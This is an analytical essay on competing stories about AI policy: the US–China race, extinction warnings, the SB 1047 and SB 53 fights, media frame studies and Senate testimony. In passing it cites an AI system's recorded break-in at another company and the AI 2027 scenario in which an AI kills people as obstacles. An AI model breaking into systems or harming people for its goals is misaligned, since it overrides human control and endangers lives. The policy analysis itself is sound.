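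Critics say the story serves the people who tell it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race turns AI developers into "strategic assets" and justifies projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure that Trump endorsed. Abiri accuses companies of preferring "freedom to accountability" and politicians of preferring simple stories. Abiri's own article casts these companies and politicians as villains and the regulator as the hero.

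The companies do gain from the story, and OpenAI and Google told versions of it in documents that asked the government for favorable policies. This shows that they had a motive, but not that they invented the race or that Washington got the idea from them. Trump had ordered action to strengthen American leadership in AI in January 2025, two months before those documents, and the Schmidt commission had reported four years earlier, though its chair came from the industry. The accusation also fits poorly with the events of September 2026, when three of the industry's best-known executives favored slowing down and the president replied that America had to win. Even this doesn't prove that the executives were acting against their interests, because an agreed slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead.

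Much of the disagreement is about which race people mean. There is good evidence of competition in commercial AI, but much less evidence that China's government is sprinting toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it "does not yet appear bent" on doing so. Alibaba's stated objective counts somewhat against that conclusion, but a company's ambition is not a national program. The United States doesn't have such a program in the full sense either, although a congressional commission on China recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. A narrator who cites the narrowing gap between models as proof that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is treating evidence of commercial competition as evidence of a national program.

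### How much is a lead worth?

Abiri asks whether giving up safety rules would help win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri rejects three assumptions on which the case for light regulation depends: that a lead would last, that rules slow companies substantially, and that the gain in security would outweigh the added danger.

The argument about the second assumption is thin. Much of the research on whether rules hamper innovation concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and a limit on exhaust fumes is not much like a safety test for an AI model. The first assumption is more important, and both sides can use the shrinking gap between America and China to support their case. Supporters of the race story see a rival catching up, while Abiri sees proof that a lead disappears within months, so it makes no sense to sacrifice permanent safeguards for one.

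Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a few months could be decisive if AI takes over AI research. Whether such a short lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a Chinese laboratory follows the same path as an American one, always three months behind. If some measure of capability doubles once a year, the American laboratory is about 19% ahead (2^(3/12) = 1.19). If AI speeds up the research so much that capability doubles every month, the same three months put the American laboratory at eight times the Chinese level (2³ = 8), and it might have weapons or defenses that the Chinese one can't yet match.

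So a short lead matters little if AI progress is steady, but may matter a great deal if progress is explosive. Even then, a spy who copied the leading model could erase that lead in an afternoon, which is the best argument for the fourth remedy in the table. The extinction story is also most worrying if progress is explosive.

### When danger becomes a reason to arrive first

Amadori and colleagues compare two sets of beliefs that they call the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine. People who hold either one expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree mainly about whether its builders can control it. Under the dominance doctrine they can, so there is a reason to be first, because the first country to build it could dominate all the others. Under the extinction doctrine, the builders can't control it and the first country to build it loses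 along with everybody else.

Many narrators accept that the technology could be catastrophic and conclude that America should therefore build it before China does. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports a mild version from Trump, who said that winning would itself help to address the risks. In Aschenbrenner's more developed version, once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

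| | Extinction story | Race story | Combined story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Villain, or what the villains are building | The prize | A danger that the right owner can tame |
| China | A necessary partner | Villain | A villain who would be careless or cruel with it |
| American companies | Villains, heroes or both | Heroes | Heroes, provided they arrive first |
| Victims | Humanity | Americans or the free world | Humanity |
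| Moral | Slow down together | Speed up | Speed up now and be careful later |

The combined story has the same structure as the reasoning Jacob Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, that nobody else would act responsibly. It works only if four claims are all true: somebody is bound to build the technology, the rival would be more dangerous with it, the winner can control it, and the winner's lead is long enough for safety work.

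The last claim looks weakest. If Abiri is right that a lead disappears within months, even a short American pause could use it up, assuming that Chinese developers kept going at the same speed. Racing harder might lengthen the lead, but Rendall and colleagues argue that it would also push both sides to cut corners on safety, which the lead was supposed to leave time for. They add that at most one country can win, that it might not be the United States, and that fear of losing could make a war more likely, especially over Taiwan. There is still a serious argument for the combined story, since an American pause would do little good if a less careful government finished the work. That argument depends heavily on China's intentions, the part of the story with the least evidence.

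Others combine the same two stories but draw the opposite moral. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff". In this version, the villain is the race itself, or the distrust behind it, and the heroes would have to be the two governments acting together. Rendall and colleagues likewise want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with China.

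Trump and Xi Jinping had a chance to take up those roles when they met in September. Trump said beforehand that superintelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He also spoke for Xi, saying, "That is China's position also."

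## How do the rival camps turn one another into villains?

NPF researchers have long expected groups losing a policy fight to dwell on villains (the devil shift) and groups winning one to dwell on their own heroes (the angel shift). The losing side needs new allies, and a frightening enemy may attract them, while the winning side already has enough support and would rather keep things calm.

Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) reviewed early tests of whether winners and losers in policy disputes differ in their use of the devil shift and the angel shift, and called the results inconsistent. In a dispute over wind turbines off Cape Cod, the winners moved from the devil shift to the angel shift. In Swiss debates about schools, the winners used the angel shift more than the losers did. But two studies found no difference between winners and losers, and in another the winners used the devil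 shift.

One difficulty is deciding who is losing. Gottlieb, Bertone Oehninger and Arnold (2018), in *"No Fracking Way" vs. "Drill Baby Drill"*, analyzed editorial pages from two newspapers in central New York. When they sorted narrators by whether they portrayed themselves as losing, the losers used the devil shift, as expected. When they sorted them by which side actually got its policy, both sides used it. People who complain of losing usually blame someone for it, so the first way of sorting is close to circular.

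In *Shaping the Scope of Conflict in Scotland's Fracking Debate*, Stephan (2019) studied 226 newspaper articles from 2011 to 2017. Opponents of fracking began with a strong devil shift and ended with a mild angel shift after the Scottish government moved toward their position. That fits the hypothesis, but over the whole period the side that was ahead still showed a slight devil shift. Stephan suggests that people vilify one another more when nobody knows what the regulator will do. If that is right, vilification should be common in the AI debate, because the rules for AI are unsettled almost everywhere.

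Other studies also give reason to doubt that losing groups vilify their opponents more. *The devil we know and the angel that did not fly* (Pattison, Cipolli and Marichal, 2022) examined tweets about fracking in New York before and after the state stopped it, and found that the industry's supporters did not vilify their opponents more after losing. *Angels versus Devils* (Merry, 2019) found that American gun groups, which have been fighting for decades, glorified themselves more often than they vilified each other, and that their choice of characters varied with the purpose of the message. A text full of villains is therefore poor evidence that its narrator is losing, because the villains may only reflect the kind of text it is.

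### SB 1047 and its villains

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a very large model to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks, publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments.

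The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led much of the campaign against SB 1047. Its partner Anjney Midha gave the opponents' story in an interview the firm published, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). The supporters' story is clearest in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that includes comments from the three groups that sponsored the bill. Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a message to the state senate.

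| Role | Midha, against the bill | Wiener and the sponsors, after the veto | Newsom, vetoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Startups, academics, open-source developers | The public, including the young | The public, if the law gives it false confidence |
| Villain | Legislators, large companies that would exploit the rules, malicious users | "Massive corporations", a rich industry, at times Newsom | Unnamed "bad actors" |
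| Hero | Founders who call their representatives | The bill's own coalition | California's officials and their experts |
| Moral | Punish misuse and leave models alone | Make safety testing compulsory | Regulate, but on better evidence |

Both sides cast the largest technology companies as villains. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that big companies with "armies of lawyers" would bend its rules against smaller rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with this charge. The charge could still be true, since a company can dislike a rule that would hurt its competitors more, but Midha offered no evidence that the large companies wanted the bill.

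Some portrayals of opponents as villains rested on claims that anyone could check. Y Combinator, another startup investor, wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this a "scare tactic", because perjury means knowingly lying under oath and an honest mistake about a model is not a crime. Wiener was right about that, but legislators later removed the criminal penalty.

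Midha also warned that the bill would soon reach startups as computing became cheaper. But it covered only models that passed both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of its scope. Midha's interviewer went further and said that a 1990s Apple computer would have counted as a national security threat. The computing threshold was 10²⁶ operations over a model's whole training. Even at ten billion operations a second, which is faster than that computer, reaching it would take more than 300 million years.

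These errors made startups look like victims of a law that mostly did not apply to them. Midha argued more convincingly that nobody had settled whether salaries, data and failed training runs counted toward the $100 million threshold. Kohler reports another serious objection from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said outside developers might avoid building on an open model if its maker could be forced to shut it down.

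*Lies and deception*, an article attacking a16z's campaign, accuses the firm of dishonesty as well as error. Its best evidence is that, after Wiener amended the bill to exempt models outside a developer's control, the firm kept saying the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. That suggests at least carelessness, but establishing a lie would require knowing what the firm's partners believed.

The bill's supporters overreached too. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored it, said its failure demonstrated the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Industry pressure may have swayed Newsom, but both houses had passed the bill over the objections of three of the richest AI developers, so the industry's influence had limits. Newsom also objected that a law based only on a model's size could miss small, dangerous models and would apply the same strict standards to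 a large model's most basic uses. Those objections deserve an answer on their merits. Wiener's office replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those complaints are compatible, because a law can be too strict about basic uses of large models and still miss dangerous small ones.

The two sides were more polite when they wrote to each other. In a letter of August 2, a16z (2024) told Wiener it was "confident that your intentions are to protect the security of Californians", and Wiener had called the investors "respected, talented organizations". A coder would record the harm in the firm's letter as inadvertent. In June, the same firm had accused legislators of chasing "entirely non-existent concerns". Merry found the same pattern among gun groups, whose portrayals changed with the purpose of the message.

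Journalists called the two camps "doomers" and "accelerationists". Fortune (2024) wrote that the fight could look like a clash between the two, but warned that this picture hid serious concerns on both sides. Either nickname makes it easy for readers to dismiss an argument as a product of someone's temperament.

### SB 53 and a quieter story

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on advanced AI, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed it in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the bill took a "very light-touch approach" based on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks but may choose their own standards. All developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

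Legislators narrowed the bill further to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. The higher threshold made it much harder to cast startups as the victims.

The supporters' story also changed. In his statement in the committee's analysis, Wiener named no company as a villain and said the bill would show "that safety does not stifle success". The sponsors had blamed the governor in 2024, but he was now partly a hero because the bill implemented the advice of his own group. Anthropic supported the bill outright, alongside labor and civil society organizations. Two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 returned, joined by a group called the Secure AI Project, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group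 and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

Having fewer villains may not explain the bill's greater support, because the bill was also much weaker, and a company has less reason to fight a duty to publish its own plans than a duty to submit to an auditor. The texts also differ in kind, since a senator has more reason to sound angry in a press release after losing a bill than in a summary meant to win votes. The change fits the hypothesis that losers vilify their opponents, but it would probably have looked much the same if the hypothesis were false.

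### Five answers to the warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, and AI executives' subsequent calls for a slowdown, provoked several counter-stories. Lennard (2026) and Serazio (2026) both make their accusations in their titles: *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* and *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Ball argues that the industry imposed the story on everyone else. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks the forecasts themselves.

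In all of these stories, the warning is the problem and the people who spread it are to blame. The stories differ on how deliberately those people act.

| Counter-story | Who is to blame | Causal mechanism | What it objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction (Lennard) | Technology executives | Intended, or merely convenient for them | Their motives and the effect of the warning |
| Sales pitch (Serazio) | Companies that need investors and customers | Intended or inadvertent | Their motives |
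| Industry invention (Ball) | The AI industry | Intended, though the inventors may now believe it | The framing and the speakers' authority |
| Hoax (Trump) | Unnamed "negative forces" | Intended | The claim and the speakers' honesty |
| Faulty reasoning (Pinker) | Forecasters | Inadvertent | The claim |

Whatever the executives believe, Lennard writes, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing harms that AI already causes. She finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. All of this could be true and AI could still be dangerous, so her argument doesn't answer Coxon's claim. It is about attention, and experiments can test whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns.

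Opponents of regulation made the same accusation in 2024. Midha, a venture capitalist, called safety concerns about AI "a complete distraction" and cast the officials who wanted to restrict AI companies as villains, whereas Lennard, a critic of "fascist billionaires", casts the companies' own leaders in that role. A researcher who recorded only the word "distraction" would put Midha and Lennard in the same camp.

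Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that warnings about AI ending civilization also make it seem able to handle routine tasks such as email. That impression is useful when OpenAI and Anthropic are considering trillion-dollar stock offerings. This plausibly explains why a company might tolerate such talk, but it is hard to test, because calling a product perfectly safe could also help sell it. Serazio's research on more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so advertisers seem to prefer reassurance. Investors may react differently, although Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

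Ball says the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the probabilities. Ball argues that technology companies have "groomed" the public to believe that only the companies understand what they are building. Ball also attacks the speakers' standing, calling Coxon a "junior researcher" and saying that he and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, may be "mere foot soldiers".

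Who makes a claim matters more for some claims than for others. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal judgment, so it is fair to ask what he knows and what he stands to gain. An AI system's break-in at another company is on record, so Coxon's rank is irrelevant to it. Ball's own history also weakens the claim that the industry invented the story, because it includes the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies may have amplified an existing fear.

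"Hoax" is the harshest of the five charges because it means someone knowingly made up the danger. Supporting that charge would require evidence of deceit, and the remark included none. The charge is also inconsistent with Trump's position in November that the risks were real enough to need managing.

### Arguing with the forecast

Pinker, a psychologist, comes closest to disputing the claim itself. His essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker mocks this estimate by comparing it with the odds of a politician winning a presidential nomination, and notes that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was only six weeks away.

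Pinker ridicules a prediction, and he compliments Alexander as a writer. The point about the date is weaker than it looks, because in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, after several years in which AI appears to be going well. A quiet 2027 would count against the forecasters' timetable but would not settle whether the scenario's ending is possible.

Pinker argued in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. That is a real objection to stories in which a clever machine turns evil. In the *AI 2027* scenario, however, the system kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories. A critic of that scenario has to show why a system with a goal other than domination would not treat people as obstacles, or why its makers could stop it. This disagreement is about how AI systems will behave, and questioning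 anyone's motives can't resolve it.

### How those who warn reply

Coxon expected to be accused of salesmanship and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The denial itself proves little, but demanding a possible ban on making models more capable would be an odd way to sell them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, which counts against the view that the warnings serve the speaker's employer. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander's offer is some evidence that he was confident, but Pinker's refusal doesn't show that he wasn't.

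Kohler reported that Wiener answered the charge of distraction by saying that other bills dealt with harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the 30 days before the veto. In that case, at least, work on catastrophic risk did not stop legislators from acting on present risks.

People who warn of extinction also question their opponents' motives. Bengio's confession of "motivated reasoning" implies that others in the field may be deceiving themselves in the same way. This is the sales-pitch argument turned against the other side, and it has the same weakness.

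Critics often describe AI companies and their allies as gamblers. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and two years earlier Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had called Newsom's veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". This charge of recklessness is fairer to executives who have publicly acknowledged the danger than to Newsom, who agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but disagreed about which law would help.

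### Money behind the stories

Nearly everyone prominent in these fights has something to gain. The investment firm a16z puts money into AI companies that SB 1047 might have affected. Li, who warned that the bill would harm universities, was reportedly developing an AI startup. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid staff to argue for the bill. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that bind its competitors as well as itself, though complying with the law it supported would also have been a burden. Lennard adds that people who profit from AI may well profit from spending on AI safety too.

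Some of the money now goes directly into elections. A super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates, ran attack ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TechCrunch report, the committee had backing from a16z, OpenAI and other industry leaders, and this was its first direct attack on a legislator who supported regulating AI.

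Bores presented the attack as proof that the bill mattered. In NPF terms, the ads let Bores cast their well-funded backers as the villain and himself as the hero who stood up to them. The spending is good evidence that the backers wanted Bores to lose, but it isn't evidence of whether the bill would have made anyone safer.

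## Which story is told most often, and who gets to tell it?

The largest counts of AI news record topics and frames but not characters, so they can't show whether journalists most often blame China, a chatbot or a chief executive. Much of the coverage is about products, money and regulation, and may not include any of the three stories. Smaller studies provide more evidence about who is blamed. Lists of witnesses show who gets to assign that blame.

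### Two large counts

GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world, recorded 1,116,091 articles between November 2022 and June 2026 that mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and showed some sign of being about governance. Researchers searched these articles for six frames using keywords in nine languages, then checked each match with software that compares meanings. They confirmed at least one frame in 455,349 articles, or 40.8%.

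Regulation was the most prominent frame, at 16.6% of the articles, but the search favored it because many of the search terms also counted toward that frame. Averaging the monthly scores for each frame shows roughly how the emphasis changed. These scores are not percentages, and they are more useful for comparing years than for comparing frames.

| Frame | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
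|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and governance | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Risk and safety | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Economic competition and labor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Innovation and opportunity | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Rights and privacy | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Misinformation and integrity | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Risk reached its highest monthly score, 1.63, in October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. By June 2026 it had fallen to 0.25. The data stop about two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so they can't show whether the warnings of that autumn reversed the decline.

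The European Commission's research center and the European Parliament published the other large count, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025). It covers 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets worldwide, dated January 2022 to July 2025, and 4,813 from "unverified" sites, which fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had linked to false information. Mainstream outlets ran fewer than 1,000 articles a month in 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. Coverage peaked in January 2024 and had fallen by nearly half by March 2025.

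Software sorted the articles from the busiest periods into 14 frames. In the mainstream press, the economic frame and one about proposing and judging policies were especially common, and outlets in EU countries emphasized policy more than other outlets did. Frames about health and safety and about the resources AI needs were also common. On the unverified sites, security and defense was the most common frame.

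Positive headlines outnumbered neutral and negative ones in the mainstream press throughout the period, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative. But many of the positive headlines were about start-ups winning investment or awards, and many of the negative ones were about companies running out of money. So the figures partly measure good and bad business news, and don't show that most journalists present AI as a hero.

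### Why a frame count is not a villain count

None of the three stories has a category of its own in the GDELT data.

| Story | Closest frame | What else the frame includes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Risk and safety | Any other harm or threat from AI |
| Bias | Rights and privacy | Data protection, civil liberties, copyright |
| Race | Economic competition and labor | Jobs, automation, rivalry between companies |

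A rise in "economic competition and labor" could come from articles about China or from articles about layoffs. Even a narrower category would not show who the villain is. A report on Coxon's accusations and a report on President Trump's "hoax" remark could both fall under "risk and safety", although the villains are the companies in the first and the people who warn in the second.

A study's search terms also limit which stories it can find. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues required a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the headline or roughly the first 300 characters, so they might have missed articles about superintelligence. The main topics they list for May and June 2023 include Nvidia's share price and Samsung's ban on ChatGPT at work, but not the extinction statement that the heads of three leading AI companies signed on May 30.

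The Greek search terms, by contrast, included "artificial intelligence" on its own, which probably explains why another main topic for May 2023 was the Greek government's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools. Searching for a single product also gives different results. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and finds a strong emphasis on education and professional roles.

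*Framing Generative AI* (2026) comes closer to counting characters. It examines whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* hold responsible for creating ethical problems with generative AI (roughly, the villains) and for solving them (roughly, the heroes). Both newspapers placed responsibility on society more often than on individuals. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the unequal society in some versions of the bias story is more typical of the news than the named executives in Coxon's story.

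### Is American news unusually worried?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 English-language articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted any lesson as a moral, whereas in the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) a moral is a policy solution.

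"Skepticism", "greed" and "bias" were more typical of North American articles, while "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical of articles from other regions. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a moral about caution, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. In North America, 40.8% of articles that mentioned AI without being mainly about it were negative, compared with 33.1% of articles about AI. Both figures were well above those for the other regions. Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution mostly reflects a gloomy style of journalism rather than special concern about AI.

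The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. According to the instructions printed in the paper, the models had to judge whether the story represented *AI* positively or negatively, not whether the story was gloomy in general. Adjusting for that judgment may therefore remove the concern about AI that Piper and Pearman wanted to isolate. The regional difference is real in these newspapers, but its cause is still unclear.

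### Bias and extinction in Spanish newspapers

A much smaller study allows a direct comparison of two of the stories. In *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026) started with 306 items about the EU's main AI law, published in four Spanish digital newspapers from January 2020 to August 2024, and marked the themes in each passage.

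| Theme | Coded passages |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data | 277 |
| Bias by gender, race or vulnerability | 199 |
| Disinformation | 159 |
| Jobs | 135 |
| Damage to democracy and elections | 93 |
| Existential and philosophical risks | 32 |

Passages about bias outnumbered those about existential risk by six to one, partly because the law bans certain practices and protects fundamental rights, so its coverage was bound to mention discrimination. The race story appeared in a European form, in which Europe wins by writing the rules and the hero is the regulator, whom Vice President JD Vance cast as an obstacle. China came up in 68 passages and the United States in 44, while 176 presented the EU as a world leader in regulation.

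The newspapers tended to portray digital rights groups as guardians and large technology companies as opponents of strict rules. Company lobbying still got slightly more attention, with 79 passages to 62 for the activists. Coverage varied more between newspapers. *El Diario* quoted several rights groups directly and often, while *El Español* mentioned none. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez add that the coverage seemed to address politicians and experts more than the users whom the law protects. Their coders reached full agreement only after several rounds of discussion, so that agreement is weak evidence that the coding was reliable.

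The Spanish newspapers wrote about risks in 488 passages and benefits in 247, which seems to contradict the positive tone that Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because a search for generative AI finds articles about start-ups and new products, while a search for a law about risk finds more discussion of risks.

Politics may matter as much as geography. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied news from 27 countries. According to the Spanish researchers, it found that right-wing outlets stressed existential risks, while left-wing European outlets stressed harm to society and legal rights. American politics in 2026 did not fit this pattern neatly, since a Republican president was dismissing the extinction story and Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development.

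### Whom AI professionals blame

*Method, Mind, and Morality* combines interviews with a software analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Newspapers gave relatively more space than Twitter to the parts of AI systems, such as chips and devices, and relatively less to social issues. The analysis produced clusters of words related to all three stories: a Twitter cluster that includes "take over" and "wipe out", a newspaper cluster about China's rise, and a cluster about bias in each source.

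The researchers interviewed 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, 13 of them twice. In the news and on Twitter, people often discussed companies and politicians, the usual candidates for blame, but the professionals most often blamed the data. One said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI". Another described systems built from so many pieces that "no one has full accountability". Some developers blamed developers instead. One of them thought it wrong to excuse a bad result by pointing to bad data, and said, "We just can't blindly close our eyes".

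Blaming the data is convenient for the people who build the systems, but they may also be sincere and sometimes correct. The earlier question of whether a machine can be a villain has practical consequences for people other than coders. One participant, who had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organization, recalled that the committee broke up without adopting any standard, partly because members were frustrated that they could not make AI into a moral agent.

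The researchers found their interviewees, half of whom lived in the United States, through LinkedIn events. The answers show which explanations circulate among people like these, but not how common each is in the industry.

### Who testified in the Senate

Leaders became more visible in AI news after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of 49,120 sentences from 5,846 articles, found that references to leadership were among those that changed most. It suggests this may be because of AI's growing presence in business and politics. Several of those leaders also spoke to Congress.

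*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The paper says that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. Its own list of all 21 witnesses gives a more mixed picture:

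| Background in the paper's list | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Industry and research together, or formerly in industry | 5 |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
| News media and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 witnesses had past or present ties to the industry. But a witness's employer is a poor predictor of which story they will tell, since the thirteen included William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticize it, and Yoshua Bengio.

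Nobody on the witness list represented a union or appeared as a person whom an algorithm had harmed. The only link to civil society was David Evan Harris, an academic whom the list describes as formerly part of it, although it also gives him a current post at an initiative on technology and democracy. Publishers and broadcasters, who have trade associations, had three witnesses and complained that AI companies were using their journalism without payment. Someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, could appear in these hearings only if another person's testimony mentioned him.

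The paper identifies two assumptions that witnesses and senators shared, besides the belief that American AI companies serve the nation. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped it would one day help cure cancer, but said current systems "aren't yet capable" of it. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, valued AI that matches human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more.

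The other assumption is that nobody can stop AI. Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all testified at the second hearing, so the Senate did hear from people who take the extinction story seriously. But when Blumenthal brought up a pause, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Legislators can hear the story's warning and still reject its moral, in this case a pause, as impractical.

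The paper argues that senators took these assumptions from the industry, but the order of its examples doesn't support this. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons warned about Chinese values at the first hearing, before the start-up founder cautioned against the Chinese model at the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, or both groups may have drawn on clichés that were already common. The paper also selects examples of each assumption without counting how often anyone challenged it.

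Senators sounded confident about AI's benefits in the same years that Piper and Pearman found North American news unusually cautious. The selection of quotations may also explain this apparent conflict, because quotations chosen to illustrate optimism can't show how optimistic the hearings were as a whole.

### Experts in British and Canadian consultations

Governments also hear from experts through consultations. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) reflect on contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada. They describe the roles of researchers and other experts as often ambivalent. Taking part gives experts a chance to influence policy, but it also makes them part of a process that hype and a sense of inevitability tend to dominate. An expert who criticizes a government's plan may improve it, or may only let the government say it listened to critics.

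This is the testimony of two participants, not a count of who took part. But they describe the same sense of inevitability that appears in the Senate hearings, even though the countries have different political systems and the events were of different kinds. Powell and McKelvey also cite a December 2023 *Globe and Mail* report in which critics called Canada's federal consultations on AI rules "heavily skewed toward businesses". The complaint resembles the one about the Senate, though the critics were a party to the dispute.

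Rights groups fared better in some of the Spanish newspapers than before the Senate subcommittee, perhaps partly because reporters can call campaigners at any time, while witnesses have to be invited. The law itself may also have helped, because journalists covering limits on facial recognition have an obvious reason to call a digital rights group. Senators considering how to regulate chatbot makers have an obvious reason to invite the makers.

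## Which stories move legislators and other officials?

In late 2021 two political scientists at Purdue University, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, emailed every state legislator in the United States about AI. Some emails told a version of the race story and others a version of the bias story. Legislators showed more interest in emails that told a story than in emails that only introduced the sender, and they were as interested in ethics as in competition. This is still the best evidence on how officials react to stories about AI, although it measures attention rather than votes and doesn't cover the extinction story.

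### Six emails to 7,300 offices

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, gave background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three versions was framed around either competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about the arrest of Robert Williams after a false face recognition match.

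All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the links, registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, a gap small enough that they call the two equally effective. The two frames also did equally well, which surprised them because officials often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. In a later summary, they add that this was true of both parties.

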